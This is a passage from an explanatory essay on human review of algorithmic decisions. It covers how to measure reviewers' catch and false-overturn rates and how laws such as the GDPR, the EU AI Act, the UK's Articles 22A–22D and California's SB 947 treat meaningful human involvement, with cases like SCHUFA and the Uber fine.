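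Workers investigated 66 per cent of the calls that the system had labelled mandatory and overruled it on the other 34 per cent. They overruled 43 per cent of the wrong labels, so they were somewhat better than chance at picking those out, but they still followed the other 57 per cent.

Staff did much better when the system had underestimated the risk. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. They still seem to have taken the system into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that it would have labelled mandatory with correct inputs, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent.

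De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this performance. Workers heard the call itself, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and newer staff may not do as well. The system did not explain its scores. Displaying the inputs might have revealed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. The county disclosed the fault, which it has since corrected, and worked with the researchers.

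"Wrong" here means only that the displayed label differed from the one the model would have given with correct inputs. Even with correct inputs, the model could be wrong about a child. A worker might also override a score without thinking it inaccurate, for example by accepting that the risk was high but turning down an investigation because someone had visited the family recently.

These results are in tension with the more pessimistic view of human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green surveyed 41 policy documents and compared what they expected of reviewers with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies give governments a false sense of security about faulty systems. Allegheny's workers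 did part of what such policies ask, under conditions that many offices don't provide. But their record doesn't refute Green, because they were hardly reliable, following 57 per cent of the wrong labels.

American judges also overrule risk scores often, but not necessarily where the scores are wrong. Many courts use these scores when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. Supporters expected the scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, the reduction was small or absent, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations. A 2019 study of bail in Kentucky by Alex Albright found that judges overrode the scores of low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened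 the racial gap in jailing.

A statewide average override rate would hide any difference between Black and white defendants. If judges override 20 per cent of the recommendations for 1,000 defendants, half of them Black and half white, the rate could be 20 per cent for each group, or 30 per cent for one and 10 per cent for the other.

The direction of the machine's error can also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

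### The same override rate can mean very different things

In terms of the machine's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate h and her false-overturn rate f,

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

If a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of its errors and overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs, her override rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039, or 3.9 per cent. In 10,000 cases, she changes 390 outputs. Other reviewers could change the same number of outputs but correct far more or far fewer errors.

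| Which 390 outputs the reviewer changes | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 390 | 0 | 110 |
| 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| A random selection | about 19 | about 371 | about 851 |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 390 | 890 |

The machine alone would have left 500 errors. A manager who sees only the 3.9 per cent cannot tell whether the reviewer has removed most of those errors or added nearly 400 more.

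Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the machine improves and its error rate drops from 5 to 3 per cent, the reviewer's override rate falls to just over 3.1 per cent. It falls to almost the same level if the machine doesn't change but a tired reviewer's catch rate drops from 40 to 25 per cent. Managers could not tell from their report whether the machine had improved or the reviewer was catching fewer of its errors.

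An override rate becomes informative when the office has some idea of the machine's error rate. A reviewer cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs she changes, so the share of errors she corrects cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish system put even 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, counsellors corrected at most 0.58 ÷ 5, or about 12 per cent, of those mistakes by changing the result. They may have prevented others through the answers they recorded. But nobody knows the system's true error rate, and it is hard to define one without agreement on which profile a person should have had.

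A machine's error rate also limits how many of a reviewer's changes can be correct. If she changes 10 per cent of its outputs and only 5 per cent are wrong, at least half of her changes must be mistakes. This assumes that she changes outputs only to correct them, so the calculation would be unfair to the workers in Allegheny, who had other reasons to turn down an investigation.

### How an office can measure its reviewers

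Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. Several kinds of evidence are better than an override rate, and the easiest to collect is review time. If a file takes at least two minutes to read and the reviewer approves it after five seconds, she has not read it. A long review time proves much less, so review times are mainly useful for finding reviews that cannot have been genuine. Managers should look at the whole spread of times, because an average of three minutes could come from spending nine minutes on a third of the files and a few seconds on the rest. The hiring managers who concentrated on green candidates might well produce this pattern.

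Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, as long as the office cancels any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone. Suppose the reviewers catch all 59 of 59 seeded errors. If their true catch rate for such errors were 95 per cent, the probability of a perfect score would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A lower catch rate would make a perfect score even less likely. The office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its reviewers catch more than 95 per cent of errors like these. With 58 seeded errors, the probability would be 5.1 per cent, slightly too high to support that conclusion.

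Even reviewers who catch 99 per cent of such errors have a 45 per cent chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 59. An office that allows one miss needs 93 seeded errors to reach the same conclusion. To show that the catch rate exceeds 99 per cent, it needs reviewers to catch 299 seeded errors without a miss.

Most offices will probably get a much worse result, but it will still be useful. If reviewers catch 24 of the 59, their estimated catch rate is 41 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 29 to 53 per cent. This estimate is precise enough to show that the office has a problem, but not to detect a modest improvement after training.

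The office also needs some outputs it knows are correct, so that it can measure the false-overturn rate at the same time. It should avoid applying the group's result to individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers share the 59 errors, each sees about three, so a perfect group score is very weak evidence about any one reviewer.

### Why seeded errors may be easier to catch

The 95 per cent applies only to errors like the seeded ones, and whoever writes those can include only mistakes they have thought of. Beck's participants caught 82 per cent of swapped digits and other spelling mistakes but only 31 per cent of errors in applying the reporting rules. An office that seeded swapped digits would overestimate how many of its machine's errors reviewers catch if the machine mostly misapplied rules.

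Ghanem proposes a way to measure this gap when one system checks software that another has written. He divides the checker's miss rate on the first system's own flaws by its miss rate on independently seeded flaws. A ratio of 1 means the checker does equally well on both. A higher ratio means it tends to miss the flaws the first system tends to make. The same calculation would work for human reviewers. By Beck's figures, the office's reviewers missed 69 per cent of the real errors and 18 per cent of the seeded ones, a ratio of nearly 4.

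Seeding can also change how reviewers behave. A machine with an error rate of 0.1 per cent makes about 10 errors in 10,000 cases. Seeding 59 more makes errors almost seven times as common, which may itself raise the catch rate. Reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases, for instance because an invented claimant has no earlier correspondence on file.

Offices can make seeded errors more realistic by copying mistakes the machine has made before. They might take these from audits or successful appeals, remove the identifying details and put them back in the queue. This is better than inventing errors, but it leaves out the mistakes that nobody has noticed.

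### Checking the approvals again

To find errors that reviewers missed, the office has to recheck cases they approved. In a *blind re-review*, a second person decides a random sample of these cases without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. If that person also re-reviews the outputs that the first reviewer changed, the office can estimate all three rates in the formula.

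For example, a reviewer changes 390 of 10,000 outputs. A colleague decides all 390 cases again, blind, and agrees with 200 of the changes. She also decides 400 of the 9,610 approved cases and finds that 12, or 3 per cent, were wrong, which suggests about 288 missed errors across all the approvals. The machine therefore made about 488 errors, and the reviewer caught 200 of them, a catch rate of 41 per cent. The reviewer also changed 190 of about 9,500 correct outputs, a false-overturn rate of 2 per cent. The office can use these rates to work out whether review reduces errors.

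The estimate is rough, because finding 12 errors in 400 files is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent, which would put the catch rate between 29 and 57 per cent. The second reviewer can also be wrong, and if she misses the same difficult errors as the first, the office will think its reviewers are better than they are. The office might give her more time than the first reviewer had, or let her telephone the person concerned, so that she does not just repeat the original review.

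The sample of cases to re-review must include those that got little attention the first time. An employer that re-reviewed only the candidates it interviewed would learn nothing about the ones managers rejected after glancing at a red mark.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Later outcomes can be used to check only some decisions without relying on anyone's opinion, because the decision itself determines which outcomes become known. A lender can see which borrowers repaid, but never learns whether someone it refused would have. Courts have the same problem with defendants kept in jail, since no one can observe whether they would have returned for trial if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

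Suppose a lender's system recommends refusing 1,000 applicants. The reviewer overrules it for 100 of them, and 80 of those repay, so her overrides look good. The other 900 get no loan, so the lender's records can't show how many of them would have repaid. If 450 would have, the system was wrong about 530 applicants and she caught only 80 of those errors, a catch rate of 15 per cent. If only 20 would have, her catch rate was 80 per cent.

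The Allegheny study has the same gap. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that workers had good reason to investigate the families whose scores were too low. But the county offers these services only after an investigation, so the comparison cannot show how many of the families it turned away needed help. Appeals fill only part of the gap, because they reveal only the refusals that people contest.

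One remedy is to make random exceptions. A benefits office could pay a small random sample of the claims it would normally refuse, then check later which were honest. This costs money, and for some decisions it would be indefensible. For example, a child-protection office could not leave children in apparent danger to find out whether its score was right.

Another remedy is to use an outcome that someone outside the agency records for everyone. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this in a randomised trial at another American child-protection agency, where teams of about five workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. The researchers measured outcomes using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone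 investigated their families.

When teams could consult the score, children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not follow the score mechanically or investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score helped them focus on what had changed in a family since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think that workers also considered whether an investigation would help, which the score did not predict.

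The hospital records reflect much better on these teams than their rate of agreement with the score does, though the records miss any harm that never led to an admission. A manager who looked only at agreement might have concluded that the system was failing or that the workers were too stubborn to use it. Letting the algorithm decide some cases alone would have been neither legal nor practical, so the trial had no such group and Grimon and Mills had to estimate how one would have fared. They concluded that the workers with the score probably did better than the score would have done by itself.

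## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Laws on automated decisions are usually stricter when a machine decides alone. A lender or benefits office that lets software refuse people may need a special legal ground for doing so, and may have to give them information, a hearing and a new review by a person. Many of these duties no longer apply once a person takes part in the decision, so the main question in a dispute is often whether that person's involvement was real.

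This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims a year by machine. Reading each file for six minutes would take staff 1,000 hours, while clicking "approve" after five seconds would take about 14. If regulators cannot tell the difference, the office can escape the stricter rules with about two days' work. Its claimants would be worse off than if it had admitted the machine decided, because they would lose the rights that come with an automated decision and get no real review.

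The main laws use different tests, and two of the four do not yet apply.

| Law | What it covers | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Was the decision based solely on automated processing? | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | High-risk AI systems | Can people effectively oversee the system? | From December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring |
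| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Since 5 February 2026 |
| SB 947 (California) | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Did a person corroborate an output on which the employer primarily relied? | From 1 July 2027 |

### "Solely" automated: the GDPR and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

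Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture from the reviewer, because the word "solely" would mean little if any click by an employee counted as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

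The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, since the German court still had to decide whether national law authorised it. But it means that Article 22 can still apply when an employee is involved at the end of the process.

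The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a low override rate does not prove that staff rely on the score, because they may simply agree with it. A lender could test this by having staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the score. If their decisions match the score 98 per cent of the time, seeing it changes little, but if they match only 75 per cent of the time, the score probably determines the result in about a quarter of cases. A regulator that looked only at override rates would give staff a reason to change a few results for show.

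In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that an organisation can make a decision by automated means alone even when a person could have made it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### The Uber fine

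SCHUFA's case at least involved an employee at the lender. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty yet under Article 22, over decisions in which, according to the AP, no human took part.

The official summary is *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. It covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it suspected fraud or when customers rated the driver too low. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked. The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers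 enough about them. It accepts that Uber has since stopped both violations.

The AP found that no human had assessed the decisions before drivers lost their income. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The order matters because a driver blocked by the software on Monday loses three days' earnings even if a careful reviewer clears them on Thursday.

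The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP had already fined Uber twice over the same complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

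Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine, according to a Reuters report by Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it has never automated permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

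The two accounts of permanent deactivation contradict each other, and Uber's internal records should show which is right. The temporary suspensions were brief, but that does not show that a person made them. Uber could still argue that losing a day or two of work is not a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply. The number of drivers is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but the AP based its calculation on Uber's turnover. By PPC Land's figures, the fine is about 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

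Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final judgment by 8 October 2026. The amount may well fall. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

Even if the courts uphold the whole fine, other companies will learn little from it about how much human review is enough, because the AP found that there was none. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt more directly with that question in an earlier case, decided in April 2023. Uber said its staff had been involved in deactivations for alleged fraud, but the court found their involvement to be little more than symbolic.

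### Oversight by design: the AI Act

Adding a human reviewer does not release anyone from the main duties in the EU's AI Act. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk largely by their use, and many systems that assess people for benefits, credit or jobs qualify. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

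Few laws mention automation bias, but making reviewers aware of it is a weak remedy. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A developer must declare how accurate its system is, but nobody has to declare how many of the system's errors the overseers correct.

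The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Because either person can block a match, two reviewers should stop more false matches than one would, but they should also reject more true ones.

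A system in one of the listed areas can still fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. An organisation might therefore try to avoid this category by describing its scoring tool as preparation for a human decision. The Act limits this by classifying any system in those areas as high-risk if it profiles people, which should include one that estimates the probability that a claimant is committing fraud.

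Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

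Under the new articles, organisations can let a machine take most significant decisions alone. Article 22B restricts this mainly where the decision uses sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. For the rest, Article 22C requires safeguards, under which the organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

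A British organisation therefore gains less from a nominal reviewer than an EU one does, because it seldom needs her to make the decision lawful. It still gains something, because the duties in Article 22C apply only when there was no meaningful human involvement. An office that passes her off as a real reviewer avoids having to offer claimants the chance to contest the decision under that article.

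The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have rejected every output but never opened a file would meet this test, though she would probably fail the general one, which depends on involvement in taking the decision. A third version applies to the police, who can withhold the safeguards where these would, for instance, prejudice an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The police provisions also came fully into force on 5 February 2026, according to their official text, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

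Parliament did not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations describing cases in which there is or is not meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out five-second approvals, or to declare that some kinds of quick sign-off are enough.

Until then, organisations depend on the regulator's guidance, which was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) for consultation on 31 March and plans to base a statutory code of practice on it. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on AI and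 automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

The ICO's approach is already fairly clear. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the reviewer's involvement must be active and genuine. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. However, the ICO's own draft impact assessment mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

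### California's duty to corroborate

California's new law gives more detail about what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader version the year before. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to "rely solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If they "primarily" rely on one, they must direct a person to corroborate the decision. An employer may not use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

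The reviewer can corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or with other relevant information. Allowing either weakens the duty considerably, because the reviewer can rely on the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner logged 60 items an hour against a target of 100. A manager opens the log, sees the 60 and confirms the dismissal. If the scanner was faulty, or the worker spent those weeks training a new colleague, the manager would not learn this from the log but would arguably have done what the law requires.

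The June version of the bill required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). That would have been harder to satisfy than the final law, which omits those words. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a summary by the law firm CDF Labor Law, tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. This is sensible advice, but the statute lists these only as examples of what supporting information may include.

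The verb "corroborate" may cause problems because it means looking for evidence that supports the output. Most people who have held a job for several years have a poor evaluation or a complaint in their file, so a manager who wants to confirm a dismissal can usually find something. A duty to look for evidence against the output as well would have guarded better against automation bias.

An employer's duties also depend on whether it relies "primarily" on a system, a term the law does not define. Fisher Phillips' *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* criticized the vetoed bill for not showing where relying "primarily" on a system becomes relying "solely" on it. The line between primary and lesser reliance matters just as much, because an employer that treats the score as one factor among many does not have to provide corroboration or notice. The law partly addresses this by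 shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that a system was used in the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

That helps only employees who find out about the system. An employer that admits it relied primarily on the system must tell the employee so in writing, confirm that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. But an employer that denies this reliance sends no notice, so the employee may never know there was anything to challenge.

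The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each of the 126 deactivations that Uber reported for 2021 counted as one violation, the total would be $63,000, although claimants can also seek damages and legal fees. The state's Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because of potential penalties and compliance costs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The June version covered independent contractors and account deactivation, but the final version protects employees against discipline and dismissal, so it probably would not help drivers like Uber's.

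### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

All these laws assume that a suitable person, given a real chance, will catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies, he found that people mostly cannot do what such policies ask of them. Some of the policies restrict decisions made by machines alone, some stress that staff are free to overrule the machine, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green thinks all of them can do harm.

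Oversight requirements can legitimise the systems they are supposed to control. Suppose an agency wants to use a fraud model that wrongly flags one honest claimant in ten. If the model refused claims by itself, the public would ask whether it was good enough to use. If a caseworker reviews the model's output, the agency can reply that she makes the decisions and will correct the errors. If she cannot correct them, her review protects no claimant, but it helps the agency put a faulty model into use and gives the agency someone to blame.

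Green would therefore move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Without that evidence, it could not deploy the system, even if it promised human oversight. The public or its representatives would review the justification and could refuse approval.

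Others reply that reviewers fail because organisations put them in impossible positions, and that the law should specify better ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes roughly this view in its 2025 briefing on human oversight. It agrees with much of Green's diagnosis, and the mistaken assumptions it lists include that the strengths of people and machines combine automatically and that a system will hand over unusual cases without being built to. But it treats these as faults in how organisations design oversight, which they can correct by giving reviewers the authority, competence, time and information to do the job. Under the AP's 2025 draft guidance on human intervention, as PPC Land reports it, reviewers must similarly have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm, and must use it when warranted.

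The disagreement is largely about how much good conditions would improve reviewers' performance. Allegheny County's child-protection staff worked under better conditions than the hurried Polish counsellors. They noticed some of their system's errors but still followed most of its wrong labels, so good conditions seem to help but not to be enough.

Legislators still have a practical reason to prefer conditions, because an inspector can check in an afternoon whether reviewers have the power to change a decision, what training they received and how many files they handle in a day. Checking whether reviewers catch errors requires cases with known answers. A regulator could ask offices for the results of tests with seeded errors as evidence that human involvement is meaningful, though none of the four laws requires such a test.

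Green's proposal also has difficulties. He designed it for government, and a private lender has no public assembly to approve its algorithms. Evidence gathered before adoption also goes out of date, because a reviewer who improved on last year's model may introduce more errors than she corrects once the vendor supplies a better one. The agency would have to repeat the test after every major update. It would also have to test how well its staff decide without the algorithm, because rejecting a flawed system protects claimants only if the staff would make fewer or less serious mistakes.

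## Can contesting a decision correct what routine review misses?

A test with seeded errors shows how well reviewers use the file, but not what the file leaves out. An appeal lets the claimant supply the missing facts, for example with a letter from a former employer showing that her job has ended.

A claimant has a stronger motive than a caseworker to find a mistake in her case. A caseworker with 80 files to read gains little from catching one more error, while the claimant may be unable to pay her rent if nobody catches it. She can also dispute the rule behind the decision. Suppose the office treats a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income. A reviewer who checks decisions against that rule will approve every refusal it produces, however carefully they read the files.

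### What a working challenge needs

The claimant first has to know that there is a decision and that she can challenge it, and many people don't. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey in which only 40 per cent of consumers believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert against an insurer's refusal, and 51 per cent were unsure. *Conceptualising Contestability* cites a survey of social media users in which many of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's decision had difficulties, such as missing instructions or no reply.

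She then needs reasons, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what an organisation must tell her. The case concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. According to the judgment, reproduced on the legal database BAILII, the company later gave CK information showing that her credit was very good. To explain the score, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

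The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision, mainly so that they can use their right to contest it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

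Suppose the company told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. If she has lived there for three, she has found the error. But the explanation helps her much less if she objects to the rule, because it doesn't show why length of residence should matter. *Conceptualising Contestability* warns that explanations of this kind are unlikely to contain enough information for a challenge in court, and that an organisation could word an explanation to discourage people from contesting.

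Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. Under the ruling, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. CK had already won her case in an Austrian court in October 2019. The EU ruling came more than five years later and still left a court in Vienna to work out what the company had to send her.

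An organisation that explains a decision after a complaint may describe how the system should work instead of what happened. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore propose keeping records from the start. Their approach comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine whether a public body made a decision properly, and seldom whether the decision was right. The four stages of their framework might produce these records in a benefits office.

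| Stage | Examples of what to record |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the office wanted the system, its risk assessment, its contract with the supplier |
| Model building | Where the training data came from, what the developers used as a proxy for fraud, the test results |
| Decision-making | The model's version, input and output; what the caseworker saw and did; what happened to the claimant |
| Investigation | Audits and their findings; what the office disclosed, and to whom |

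A claimant who suspects rubber-stamping mainly needs the records of how the decision was made. Cobbe and colleagues insist that these records must show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. A log might show, for instance, how long the caseworker had the file open.

Recording everything would create problems. The appeal reviewer might be unable to find the relevant entry among thousands, and a detailed log of vulnerable people's lives could leak or attract police interest. Cobbe and colleagues propose keeping only the information needed by people likely to demand an account, in a form they can understand.

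### A reviewer who starts again

*Conceptualising Contestability* discusses whether a person who hears an appeal should check the input data, examine how the algorithm works, or make a completely new decision. If she makes a new decision, it is unclear whether she may rely on the information the algorithm used. The paper leaves these choices to the organisation.

An appeal reviewer who sees the machine's fraud score first may repeat the caseworker's mistake for the same reason. But if she never sees it, she cannot deal with a complaint that the system misread a payslip. A reasonable compromise is for her to decide from the documents and the claimant's arguments, record that decision, and only then open the score and the log. Trials of judging before seeing the machine's output have had mixed results, but the approach worked better where people had specific evidence to reread, which a well-prepared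 appeal supplies.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest an automated decision requires more than a competent second look. The GDPR lists this right separately from the right to human intervention, so the two should mean different things. An employee who checks that the system worked correctly and confirms its decision, without any exchange with the claimant, has intervened but has not satisfied the right to contest. Sarra traces contesting to *litis contestatio*, the stage of a Roman lawsuit when the parties fixed the dispute for the judge to decide. On this view, the claimant is entitled to a hearing, a chance to present evidence, and a decision from someone equally distant from both sides.

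Treating the two rights as one also leads to a paradox. The right to contest applies to decisions that a machine makes alone. Once an employee has intervened, the decision is arguably no longer the machine's alone, so a claimant who asked for human intervention would lose her right to contest. Sarra avoids this by ranking the safeguards, so that people who use a weaker one can still use a stronger one. The regulation doesn't state this ranking, but without it people would be penalized for the order in which they asked for help.

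American health insurance provides some evidence that reviewers further from the first decision are more likely to overturn it. Patients with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, first appeal to the insurer, which usually confirms its refusal. Patients took only about 4 per cent of the refusals confirmed in 2024 to an outside reviewer. In a study of four states that KFF cites, outside reviewers overturned almost half of the refusals they considered. People who persist that far probably have stronger cases than those who give up, so this doesn't mean that half of all confirmed refusals are wrong.

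An independent reviewer can do little without the record. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body, settles social media disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to RTÉ, it decided more than 10,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, but fewer than 3,000 of those decisions concerned the content itself. When a platform fails to send the content in an eligible case, the centre makes a default decision in the user's favour, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. These users win without anyone outside the platform having examined what they posted.

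### A remedy that reaches similar cases

A successful appeal normally changes only one decision, even when the rule behind it is faulty and affects many other people. For four years, Australia used an automated system, now known as robo-debt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people demands for money. The government pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required it to prove the debt. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action. *Conceptualising Contestability*, which recounts the case, adds that governments elsewhere have pointed to their appeals procedures as a reason not to reform.

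An office can avoid this by treating each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. Suppose a claimant shows that the system counted her redundancy payment as monthly income. The office could search its records for similar payments and correct 400 other refusals before those claimants appeal. To do so, it has to record the reason for each successful appeal in enough detail to search for similar cases. The data that HealthCare.gov insurers report on their original refusals would be little help here, because the most common reason they give is "other", at 36 per cent.

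### How many people appeal, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on contested decisions come from health insurance. Medicare is the American public insurance scheme for older people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. The Medicare figures below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

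| Refusals | Number | Share that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, approval before treatment, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
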